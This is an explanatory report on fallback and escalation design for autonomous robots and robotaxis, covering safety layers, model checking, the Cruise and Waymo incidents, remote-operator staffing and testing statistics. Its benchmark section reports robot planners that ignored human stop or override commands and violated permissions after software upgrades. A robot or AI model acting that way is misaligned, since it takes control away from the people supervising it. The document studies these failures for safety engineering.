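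Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.1 m. At 1.7 m, the linen robot is certain to detect an obstacle only if it is at least 18.5 cm high. The robot is certain to detect a 15 cm obstacle only within 1.0 m, so it must be able to stop in that distance. With the same brakes, delay and margin, it can then travel at no more than 1.3 m/s. At that speed, the hospital can claim that the robot will stop for any stationary obstacle at least 15 cm high, provided the scanner and brakes work. The claim covers the body of someone lying on the floor, but perhaps not an outstretched hand, which may be below that height.

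Bansal and colleagues also show that a safety layer may use a neural network's output only if that output is independent of the function the layer is checking. If the output also feeds that function, a single fault could mislead both. For example, if one network cleans up the laser data for both the planner and the trusted controller, and deletes a thin drip stand from the data, neither will brake for it.

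*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says a Simplex layer is meant to let the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. This suggests using a failed assumption as an escalation trigger. The hospital robot could test its brakes gently at the start of each corridor and compare the measured braking with the value assumed in the proof. If the braking is weaker, the robot should slow down at once and ask someone to check the floor.

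### Checking the tier logic

The rule that moves the robot between tiers is also simple enough to verify. Designers can write it as a *finite state machine*, a list of states with the conditions for moving between them. A program called a *model checker* then examines every state the machine can reach. If each of ten readings is calm, alarming or missing, and the robot has four tiers and four stages of waiting for an answer, there are 3¹⁰ × 4 × 4, or about 945,000, combinations, and timers add more. That is too many to test on a ward, but a computer can check them all.

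The designers might ask the checker to confirm two properties of the hospital robot:

1. Whenever nobody answers a request, the robot eventually reaches its fallback, a stop in a place where it may wait.
2. Whenever a reading is missing, the next tier is at least as high as the current one.

The hospital's rule fails both. For the first, suppose a robot in Tier 1 gets no answer and heads for the nearest waiting bay. The bay is full, so the robot tries the next one, which is also full. It can drive between the two forever without stopping or reaching Tier 2. The trigger for lack of progress doesn't help, because the robot keeps moving. A time limit would fix this by making the robot stop at the nearest permitted spot and move to Tier 2 if it has not found a bay within 60 seconds.

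For the second, suppose a robot bumps into someone and goes to Tier 3. A software fault then wipes out its novelty score. A nurse releases the robot, and 30 seconds later it drops to Tier 2, because the decision table requires only Tier 2 when the novelty score is missing. An operator may then approve a movement without knowing that the score is missing. The solution is to stop the 30-second calm period from running while any reading is missing.

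The first property needs care because of the word "eventually". *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns automatically generated robot supervisors, explains that such properties depend critically on *liveness assumptions*, which are assumptions that something will happen sooner or later. If the designers assume that a robot always finds a free bay eventually, the property passes verification, but the robot still circles on a day when every bay stays full. It would be better to require the robot to stop within a fixed time and assume nothing about the bays.

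*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) sets a stricter standard for a car. Its specification allows only one operating mode to be active at a time and treats any switch from a fallback mode back to normal driving as a failure. The hospital robot would violate the second rule because it can return to work from a waiting bay after a calm period, even if nobody answered its call. That is acceptable if a foil balloon triggered the call, but after a failure warning the robot should wait for an answer.

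Model checking can't show whether the designers specified the right behavior. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an illustrative robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down when the radiation passes one limit. Above a higher limit, it halts where it is and waits for someone to retrieve it. A checker can confirm that the robot always halts, but stopping in high radiation is a poor choice for whoever has to fetch it.

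### When the fallback did harm

Robotaxis from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, had a fallback that moved them out of traffic after many kinds of collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her some 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. The car stopped early only because its software detected a wheel slipping, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

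The car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 vehicle systems, a software update would have kept the car still. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once every 10 million miles. Ordinary test driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the flaw.

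The manoeuvre was meant to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman calls the term misleading, because it refers only to a stable stop that reduces crash risk, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. He argues that after a collision, a car should know where every vulnerable road user is, including underneath it, before it moves, and that waiting briefly for remote assistance would be justified even if it blocks traffic. He also suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged the design.

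Waymo's recent problems show why companies want to avoid such blockages. After the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco in 2026, Waymo cars sat in gridlock until their batteries ran out. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that employees and local authorities needed several hours to clear them. The cars had stopped safely, but a stopped machine must also be able to move again once the way is clear. The hospital robot keeps enough charge to reach a bay and wait 30 minutes, which would not be enough for a blockage lasting hours. While it waits, it should switch off everything except its brakes, radio and safety sensors.

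On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) cites the mayor's count of at least five immobilised Waymo cars. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and remote operators tried for half an hour before they got it into the right-hand lane. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another car that blocked traffic at a flooded crossing. The passenger's experience suggests that the danger does not necessarily end when a person answers, since a remote operator may be unable to solve the problem quickly.

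Pulling over can be just as bad in a flood. In May, during a storm in Atlanta, a passenger's Waymo tried to pull over and drove into a flooded church car park. She told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that a company agent had to reverse it out (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The car carried out its fallback without recognising that the place it had chosen was under water.

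Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before a storm in San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A fleet that stays at its depot doesn't need a safe place to stop in a flood, so pausing service is the most reliable fallback for dangers that can be forecast. It doesn't help with sudden failures. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April. The December 2025 blackout also stranded Waymo cars at junctions.

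### Choosing where to stop

Cruise's car should have stayed still, but a car in a junction should usually move out of it, so the fallback has to depend on what has just happened and where the machine is. The illustrative table gives a fallback for each main situation in the hospital. If several rows apply, the robot follows the highest one.

| Situation | What the robot does until someone answers |
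|---|---|
| Any contact, or a person it has lost track of within 2 m | Brakes and stays still until someone has looked underneath and around it |
| Wheels slipping, or braking weaker than expected | Slows gently and stops without trying another route |
| Inside a lift | Stays against the wall and asks the lift to hold at the next floor with its doors open |
| In a fire door or corridor junction | Leaves at 0.3 m/s by the path it has already checked, then stops |
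| Open corridor | Moves to the wall and stops |

Contact takes priority because of the Cruise crash. A robot that hits someone at a fire door may therefore block it, so staff must be able to release the robot's brakes and push it aside, as the Tier 3 design already allows.

The robot can avoid most such dilemmas by planning ahead. It should enter a fire doorway only if it can see enough free floor on the other side to stop with its whole body clear of the door. The safe set in the Simplex proof then includes only states from which the robot can reach an acceptable stopping place, instead of every state from which it can brake in time. The robot may still have to stop in the doorway if someone steps into that space after it has entered, but this should happen much less often.

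The last fallback should be the simplest and best-proved part of the system. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes an automated driving system with several layers of fallback, in which a verifier checks the plans from the upper layers but not the last one. Some final layer has to run without further approval, so the hospital should limit it to braking, which engineers can analyse completely in advance.

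### Machines that fall when the power is cut

All of this assumes a machine that stays upright when it stops. On a wheeled robot, an emergency stop can cut the motors and apply the brakes. A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it may collapse if an emergency stop cuts its power. A robot 1.7 m tall can then hit a person more than a metre away who would have been safe if it had kept running.

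ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. A sensible fallback for such a robot would be to stop walking and lower itself to a kneeling or sitting position before cutting the power. But this requires working motors, sensors and software when one of them may have failed.

The proof becomes harder too. Nesti and colleagues also tested Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls unless a motor keeps moving its base. Nobody knows the exact set of positions and speeds from which the trusted controller can recover, so the monitor uses a smaller region that engineers can calculate. The pendulum's control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds, compared with 100 for the rover. A walking robot's recoverable region would also change with every step, the load in its arms and the floor. Until engineers can certify such a region,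 the hospital would do better to keep walking robots out of reach of patients than to rely on an emergency stop.

### The controller and its picture of the world

Investigators could identify no hardware or software failure in the Cruise crash. The car pulled over as it was designed to do after a side impact, although no side impact had occurred. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) develops a logic for proving that fallback designs are safe and applies it to pulling over. Such a proof can show that a car avoids every road user in its model, but it does not cover a pedestrian under the car who is missing from the model.

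Probabilistic model checkers can show how much a result depends on the model's assumptions about the world. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that treats strawberry plants at night with ultraviolet light, which harms human eyes. The robot should pause when it detects a person more than 7 m away or, failing that, between 3 and 7 m away. If someone gets closer than 3 m while the robot is moving between rows, the model counts them as injured. A good detector finds the person 99% of the time in both zones, while an ordinary one does so 40% of the time in the outer zone and 70% in the inner one.

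If each detector gets one independent chance per zone to detect an approaching person, the good one misses 0.01 × 0.01 of people, or one in 10,000, and the ordinary one misses 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. The risk differs by a factor of 1,800, even though the robot's control logic is identical in both cases and may be correct. Misses in the two zones are unlikely to be independent, because a dark coat that hides someone at 8 m may still hide them at 4 m, so even the good detector would probably miss more than one person in 10,000.

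Qin and colleagues built a software layer that checks each action a robot requests, and they proved that no action can bypass it. In their simulated trials, when conditions changed during an action, the robot continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases with the layer, compared with 100% without it. The proof could not rule out the remaining unsafe cases, because the layer often failed to detect the change.

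A proof is still useful because it narrows down what the hospital has to test. The hospital can test the scanner, the brakes and the delay separately, instead of watching robots approach trolleys in every combination of route, load and software version. It can also keep those results when only the planning network changes. To show with 95% confidence that the scanner misses fewer than one trolley in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 approaches without a miss. A robot can make these approaches at night in an empty basement, but they provide little evidence of how well the scanner detects a child running out of a doorway.

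## Providing enough people to answer

A good fallback keeps a waiting robot from hurting anyone, but the robot still needs someone who is available and answers correctly. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo with too few people available to answer within a few hours of the cut.

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city. According to Smart Cities Dive, the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across the area.

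Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote agent and waits for the answer before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company added this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked well in smaller outages.

It also caused little trouble for the first few hours of this one. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that at about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual number and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, adding to the congestion. Waymo doesn't explain the timing, though nightfall may have made the junctions harder to judge. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

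Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help, an average of just under two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that is the number of stops. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of all the stops, the car later drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two.

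Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, at least four crossings for every long stop. But a few badly placed cars can do a lot of harm. A summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026 by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, lists at least three cars that hindered emergency services. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

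At the hearing, Waymo also said the surge in requests had slowed answers on its hotline for first responders, where a 911 dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline therefore failed when the city needed it to get stopped cars moved. A company that relies on a hotline as a backup should give it separate staff.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. These changes should help in the next blackout, but other events can also stop many cars at once. Marking blackouts would not have helped with the gridlock after the Fourth of July fireworks, for example. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to it (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*).

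Pausing for a confirmation check may not count as a fallback. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car belongs at SAE Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 arguably fits better. At either level, waiting at a junction is tolerable only if the answer comes quickly, so the designer has to know how long the queue of requests can get.

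### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo staffs about 70 agents for 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Suppose, for illustration, that each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes an agent one minute. The agents then have 4,200 minutes each hour to do 3,000 minutes of work, so they are busy 71% of the time.

If the cars send requests at random and independently, standard queueing theory predicts that only about one request in 200 will wait for an available agent. The real load is probably lighter, since most answers take seconds.

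Now suppose that 800 cars are in a blackout and each asks for help after every five minutes of driving. All 70 agents drop their other work to serve them, still at one minute per request. Together the agents answer 70 requests a minute, and each answer gives one car another five minutes of driving. At any moment, 70 × 5 = 350 cars are therefore driving, and the other 450 are standing still. With *N* cars, *n* agents, *D* minutes of driving between requests and *s* minutes per request, the number standing still is

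*N* − *nD*/*s*

as long as every agent is busy. Each stop lasts 450/70, or about 6.4 minutes, including the minute with the agent.

In this example the agents can just keep up with 420 cars, of which 350 are driving and 70 are with an agent. Each additional car adds one to the number standing still.

The example is harsher than the real blackout. It would produce well over 3,000 stops longer than two minutes between 5 pm and 5:55 pm alone, about twice as many as Waymo recorded in 11 hours. The 829 cars were not all in the area at once, and many probably asked for help less often than the example assumes. But the example also assumes that Waymo's cars in other cities get no help. If the blacked-out area received only its proportional share of the agents, about 19, then about 705 cars would stand still for 37 minutes each.

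The staffing ratio doesn't show this problem. In the blackout example, each agent has about 11 cars instead of 43, yet the waits are far worse. The ratio works on an ordinary day because cars mostly run into trouble independently. A power cut, a flood or a faulty software update gives hundreds of cars the same trouble at once, so a company has to plan its staffing around such events.

### Five ways to shorten the queue

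The table applies five remedies, one at a time, to the example with 800 cars. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Change | Cars standing still | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 6.4 minutes |
| 30 more agents | 300 | 3 minutes |
| Agents answer the most urgent tenth of the cars first | 450 | 1 minute if urgent, 7.7 minutes if not |
| One answer serves every car at a junction for five minutes (200 dark junctions) | Fewer than 60 | At most 1 minute |
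| Each car asks after ten minutes of driving instead of five | 100 | 1.4 minutes |
| The company withdraws half the cars | About 70 | Just over 1 minute |

*Reserve staff* are of limited help. Each extra agent gets only five cars moving, so clearing the queue would take more than 130 agents, nearly twice the usual number. The extra agents would also have to start within minutes, and they may be slow if they rarely do the work. At the hearing, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the company could increase the number of agents to match demand. Another Waymo manager could not say how many staff the company had added for surges.

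*Ranking by urgency* can clear the way for an ambulance, though it doesn't get more cars moving overall. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have to free them in a particular order. He doesn't claim to know what happened at Waymo, but he suspects that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Ranking can fail when a car doesn't detect that it is blocking a fire station, so a company could let emergency officials move a car to the front of the queue. It could also set a maximum wait so that low-ranked cars eventually get an answer.

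If many vehicles share one answer, the workload depends on the number of junctions instead of the number of cars, but a single mistake misleads every car that relies on the answer. The safest answers to share are facts that change slowly, such as "the lights at this junction have no power". "You may go" should apply to one car at one moment, because a pedestrian may step out before the next car arrives.

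*Fewer requests* can result from a more capable machine or from a higher threshold for asking. Motional's letter to Senator Markey reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share fell to about 6% after its vehicles became better at changing lanes and going round obstacles. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show how much the total fell. Raising the threshold alone is riskier, because it produces more missed escalations.

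Waymo says its updated cars will cross dark junctions "more decisively". To judge whether that is safe, an outsider would need to know how often human agents told a car not to go when it requested confirmation. If they almost always confirmed that the car could go, the check added little except delay. If they stopped one car in 50 from pulling out in front of traffic, dropping the check would be reckless.

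*Withdrawing the fleet early*, before the queue forms, is the most dependable remedy. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after requests surged, but nearly five hours after the outage began. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive to ask about the state of the fleet. A rule triggered by the power cut itself could have started the withdrawal hours earlier, without anyone having to notice a backlog.

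Withdrawing the cars strands passengers, though, and most power cuts are too small to justify it. The cars also need somewhere to go and may have to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out to get there. Waymo had begun returning cars at about 3 pm because its own facilities were losing power. It would make sense to stop accepting new trips as soon as a large outage begins, let the cars finish their current trips, and then park them nearby.

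A company could combine shared answers with early withdrawal and keep its reserve staff for the requests that remain. Roy (2025) reports in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. The queue calculation supports their proposal because it shows that a fleet can run smoothly at 400 cars but stall at 800 with the same software and staff.

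### When the answer is wrong

A quick answer may still be wrong. In the Austin school bus case, the agent incorrectly answered "No" even though conditions were favourable. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports daylight, clear weather and a dry road. The car had no passengers and had rightly been the first vehicle to stop.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied old information. The agent probably had a licence, because they worked in Novi, Michigan, and the staff without US licences are overseas. A slow connection also seems an unlikely explanation. Waymo's typical one-way delay is only a quarter of a second even for agents abroad, and the bus was standing still, so a picture that old would have looked much the same. The delay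 on this particular connection could still have been longer than usual.

Other drivers may have led the agent to conclude that the bus was not loading children. Three cars passed the bus after the Waymo stopped, and a fourth did so before the agent replied.

The wording of the question may also have played a part. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so a "No" might mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. If the car sent the questions separately, an agent who missed the lights could still confirm that the vehicle was a school bus, and the car could wait until the bus moved off. Investigators could also see which question the agent got wrong.

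The published delays matter even less when the staff are overloaded. At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood challenged Waymo's reliance on agents in the Philippines during an emergency, and Jain replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout. The calculation supports Jain on this narrow point, because a message takes about half a second to travel to an overseas agent and back, while a car in the example waits more than five minutes for a free agent.

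### Attention, trust and time to look

People's attention fades when they monitor for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half-hour. A remote operator watching robots that almost never fail has a similar job.

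The best-known accident of this kind happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. A safety driver was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one some months earlier. The NTSB found that the driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their growing trust in the automation.

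The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. If the repeated changes had triggered an alarm and gentle braking, the driver would have had several seconds to react. An escalation rule should alert the person to trouble the machine can already measure, rather than rely on the person to notice it.

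Training alone is unlikely to prevent over-trust. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found that both experts and beginners monitor reliable automation too little when they have other tasks, and that practice did not correct this. The person who watches the robots in a control room should therefore not have other duties, such as answering the telephone.

Remote vehicle staff mostly respond to requests, which is easier to sustain than constant watching, but they still get tired. Interiano describes Aurora's staff as working 12-hour day or night shifts and leaving their workstations for every break. Most of May Mobility's staff work daytime shifts, with ten minutes' rest after every 75 minutes of work and half an hour for lunch. Tesla's staff typically do 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and a lunch break, and its software checks for inattention.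 May Mobility's schedule looks the most cautious, but a company that runs its vehicles all night also needs night shifts. May Mobility and Tesla also review how their staff handle requests, and Motional measures how long its staff take to connect and to resolve each request. The companies' letters to Senator Markey give no error rates, so outsiders can't tell which arrangement produces the best answers.

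Even an alert operator needs time to understand an unfamiliar scene. In a 2017 laboratory study, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the positions and speeds of the cars. Participants placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

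The viewers sat at a screen with nothing else to do, so a busy operator watching several cameras may need longer. A question about one object, such as a school bus, may take less time. Designers can still use the difference between positions and speeds. A robot should ask people about things that don't move, such as whether a corridor is blocked, and rely on its own sensors for how fast someone is approaching.

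The hospital's Tier 1 gives an operator ten seconds to open the camera picture, but it sets no time for understanding it. If that takes another ten seconds, a robot that keeps moving at half speed travels 10 m before anyone decides what it should do. The robot should stay at low speed until the operator responds. The operator should not be able to choose "let the robot continue" in the first few seconds after the picture opens, but a "halt" button should work at once, since a needless halt usually does much less harm than a hasty approval.

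### Staffing the hospital's control room

The hospital seems to have too many operators on an average day. It gets 109 calls a day, which take about 36 minutes to answer at 20 seconds each. Two operators on duty around the clock provide 2,880 minutes, so they spend just over 1% of their time answering calls, not counting any time spent watching robots in Tier 1. A manager who looked only at this average might cut the staff to one.

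Then a power cut stops the lifts and closes the fire doors while 60 robots are making deliveries. All 60 get stuck and request help at the same time. The two operators together answer six requests a minute, so they have dealt with 12 when the second 60-second limit runs out. The other 48 robots move to Tier 3, and each one sounds an alarm for a nurse to come and release it. Because there were too few operators, the escalation rule now leaves too few nurses to look after patients during the power cut.

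To prevent this, the software could group calls into one incident when at least five robots report the same problem within a minute. One operator would then tell all the stuck robots to wait beside the wall, and an unanswered call in that group would no longer lead to Tier 3. The software would also be linked to the building's power and fire alarms, so that it could hold back new deliveries as soon as an alarm went off. Porters would carry urgent medicines by hand.

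Grouping alarms could hide a robot with a different problem, such as one that has stopped in a fire doorway or beside a patient who has fallen. Bumper contact, a pressed stop button, a person on the floor and a robot blocking an exit must therefore still trigger separate alarms.

Suppose ten of the 60 robots still need individual answers. Each operator can answer three within the 60-second limit, so the hospital needs four trained people. It could keep the usual two in the control room and train two porters whose desks are next door, who would practise regularly so that they can use the screens quickly. The room also needs backup power, because the blackout that stops the robots may also shut down the operators' screens.

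## Testing the rule and changing the tiers over time

The hospital now has a complete design, from the sensors to the control room, but it has tested only the individual parts. It should first test the whole system where mistakes do no harm, then move towards the wards in stages.

### The order of testing

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to software that learns by trial and error, describes a typical sequence for testing and deploying it. Testing starts with held-out cases, simulated stress tests and replay on a digital copy of the system. The new software then runs silently beside the existing controller, goes into limited use, and then takes over completely. A robot that works among patients also needs staged trials with people before it runs silently on a ward.

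Developers first test the rule by *replay*, feeding it the measurements from past trips and comparing the tiers it returns with what each trip turned out to need. They can quickly find wrong tiers in known cases this way, including cases that an earlier version handled correctly. But if the new rule would have slowed the robot partway through a trip, the rest of the recording no longer applies, because the robot would have been somewhere else.

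*Simulation with injected faults* can follow those consequences. A tester can disconnect the laser scanner just as a simulated child runs out of a doorway, then repeat the run with the child half a second earlier. With ten kinds of fault, a computer can test all 45 pairs overnight. This works well for finding errors in how the parts interact, but simulated visitors behave only in ways a programmer thought of.

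*Staged trials* use the real robots, operators and wireless network in a closed ward. Staff play the patients, and a padded dummy takes their place wherever the robot might hit someone. These trials show whether operators understand the camera picture, whether anyone hears the alarm, and whether a nurse arrives within three minutes. People who know they are in a trial are probably more alert than they would be at four in the morning, so the hospital should also run some unannounced trials.

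*Silent running* tests a looser rule on real trips by recording which tier it would choose from the live measurements, while the stricter rule stays in control. Suppose the looser rule would have skipped 30 of the day's calls to the operator, and the operator prevented a problem in two of them. The hospital has then found two probable missed escalations without exposing anyone to them. Silent running will not find the cases that both rules miss.

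If the results are good, the hospital can try the looser rule on a few robots on one floor. It should first check that it can switch them back to the old rule quickly.

### What 1,000 simulated trials found

Qin and colleagues tested their software layer, which checks each action a robot requests, by injecting faults. They ran 1,000 randomised trials of each design they compared, using a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. In half the trials, the robot requested a prohibited action, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the other half, it began a permitted action and then something went wrong, such as the robot exceeding a force limit or a person walking up to it.

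The layer intercepted 96.2% of the unauthorised actions and blocked no permitted ones. Two designs modelled on existing robot safety filters, which check only before an action starts, intercepted the same share, so checking permissions in advance accounts for the interception rate. The simulation drew a clear line between permitted and forbidden actions, which made false refusals easier to avoid. Qin and colleagues expect some in real use.

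The difference was in violations that arose during an action, of which the full layer detected 61.3% and the two filters detected none. This explains most of the fall in unsafe continuation mentioned earlier, from 100% to 22.2% of cases.

The 22.2% is a share of the cases in which something had already gone wrong, not of all trips. At that rate, if conditions became dangerous during ten of the hospital's trips each day, the robot would carry on in about two of them.

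Even this may be too favourable, because the rate of unsafe continuation seems to leave out people whom the detector ignored by design. The layer detected 61.3% of the violations and continued unsafely in 22.2%, which leaves 16.5% in neither group. When Qin and colleagues set the detector's sensitivity to zero, it detected nothing, yet they recorded unsafe continuation in only 79.6% of cases. At the settings that switch on the signal for nearby people, the combined total of detected and unsafe cases rose by about 17 percentage points, which accounts for most of the missing cases. Human intrusions made up about the same share of the violations, one-sixth. If a robot that carries on beside an undetected person counts as unsafe, the true figure could be as high as 38.7%.

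The 61.3% also comes from a simulated detector, which noticed each violation with a probability that the researchers had chosen, from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the environment. These probabilities average 0.6, so a result close to 61% was almost inevitable. The trials do test the response after detection, and the layer followed its policy every time. At the highest sensitivity, unsafe continuation fell to zero, but the published results for that test don't include a count of false alarms, so a hospital can't tell how many needless stops it would have to accept.

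The simulation also drew human approvals at random, so it could not test whether an operator would approve the right actions. It did confirm that the layer blocks a risky action that has not been approved.

### What EmbodiedGovBench measures

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose a broader test of whether people can keep a robot under control. It covers seven properties:

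- using only permitted abilities
- behaving properly when sensors or connections degrade
- recovering safely from failures
- keeping to the rules in a new setting
- remaining safe after a software upgrade
- responding to human override
- leaving a complete record

The first experiment compared four robot planners in 125 scenarios in simulated homes, with 25 each for permissions, degraded conditions, recovery, upgrades and human override. In about a fifth of the scenarios, no response could satisfy every requirement.

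A planner with explicit checks scored 0.944 out of 1, while the other three scored between 0.577 and 0.723, but it completed only 69.6% of its tasks, compared with 88% to 89.6% for the others. Nearly half of the gap between its completion rate and the highest one came from the override scenarios, in which a person told the robot to stop or change what it was doing. A robot that obeys "stop" often doesn't finish its task, so some of the gap reflects correct behaviour. A hospital that chose a supplier by completed deliveries alone might get robots that ignore nurses' instructions.

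The planner with explicit checks detected all 25 overrides. Another planner, which writes its own control code, detected 56% and complied with 40%, and the remaining two detected none. A perfect result is still weak evidence of reliability, because a planner that misses 11% of overrides has about a 5% chance of detecting all 25.

Upgrades were harder. The planner with explicit checks detected every upgrade but scored only 0.32 for adapting its plan afterwards. The others detected 40% to 68% of the upgrades and violated the new permissions in 28% to 50% of cases after an upgrade.

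The overall ranking is unsurprising because the winning planner had a component for almost everything the experiment measured. The recovery scenarios were too easy, since even a planner that blindly retried scored almost full marks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in real use. The benchmark is more useful to a hospital as a list of situations to test than as a pass mark.

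### Why counting successes is not enough

Suppose the hospital wants to claim with 95% confidence that its rule misses fewer than one in 1,000 necessary escalations. The calculation that gave about 300 cases for a 1% limit now gives a much larger number of independent cases without a miss, *n*:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

At ten cases a day, that takes 300 days. If the rule misses one case during the test, the requirement rises to about 4,740 cases, or 474 days. Even a rule that misses one case in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a miss.

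The cases that matter most are much rarer than ten a day. If one case in 100 involves a person in danger, such a case occurs every ten days on average, and collecting 2,995 of them would take 82 years.

Many cases aren't independent, either. When a power cut strands 60 robots, the hospital learns how its rule handles one power cut, so the evidence is worth much closer to one case than to 60.

Missed escalations are also hard to find, because the robot did not call anyone. In the earlier example, the rule catches nine of the day's ten cases and makes about 109 calls, so the tenth case is among the 4,891 trips without a call. A reviewer who checks 100 of those trips at random each day would find a missed case about once every seven weeks. It would help to start with the trips on which a stricter rule would have called, as long as the reviewer still checks some at random.

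Simulation can supply more cases, but only if they resemble real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses prediction-powered inference to combine real and simulated results. Researchers run a small number of cases both in reality and in simulation, then use the differences to correct the results of many more simulated cases. Suppose the robot succeeds in 95% of 5,000 simulated encounters. In another 100 encounters that the hospital runs both ways, it succeeds 94 times in simulation and 88 times in reality. The simulator overestimates success by six percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 89%.

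This method makes good use of an imperfect simulator for estimating ordinary success rates, but very rare failures still have to be tested with real cases. If simulation and reality agree in all of 300 paired cases, the hospital can say with 95% confidence only that they disagree less than 1% of the time, which is still ten times the miss rate it wants to rule out. And if nobody has put plastic sheeting into the simulator, the hospital won't learn how the robot responds to it, however many simulations it runs.

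### When to relax a tier

The hospital can't collect enough evidence before the robots start work, so it should begin with more supervision than it expects to need. Qin and colleagues likewise suggest relaxing a robot's rules in stages as confidence grows. For the hospital, relaxing the rules means making a lasting change to the starting tier for a certain kind of trip, which is separate from the step down a robot makes after 30 calm seconds.

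*The Digital Apprentice* offers a rule for such changes, based on the non-overlapping evaluation windows described earlier. For each skill, it calculates the correction rate in every window:

*ρ* = outputs that a person corrected / all outputs in the window

A person may authorise more autonomy only if the agent's latest correction rate is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three measurement windows earlier. If a validated quality score is available, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass it. The agent loses autonomy automatically if its correction rate rises too far or its inputs become too unfamiliar.

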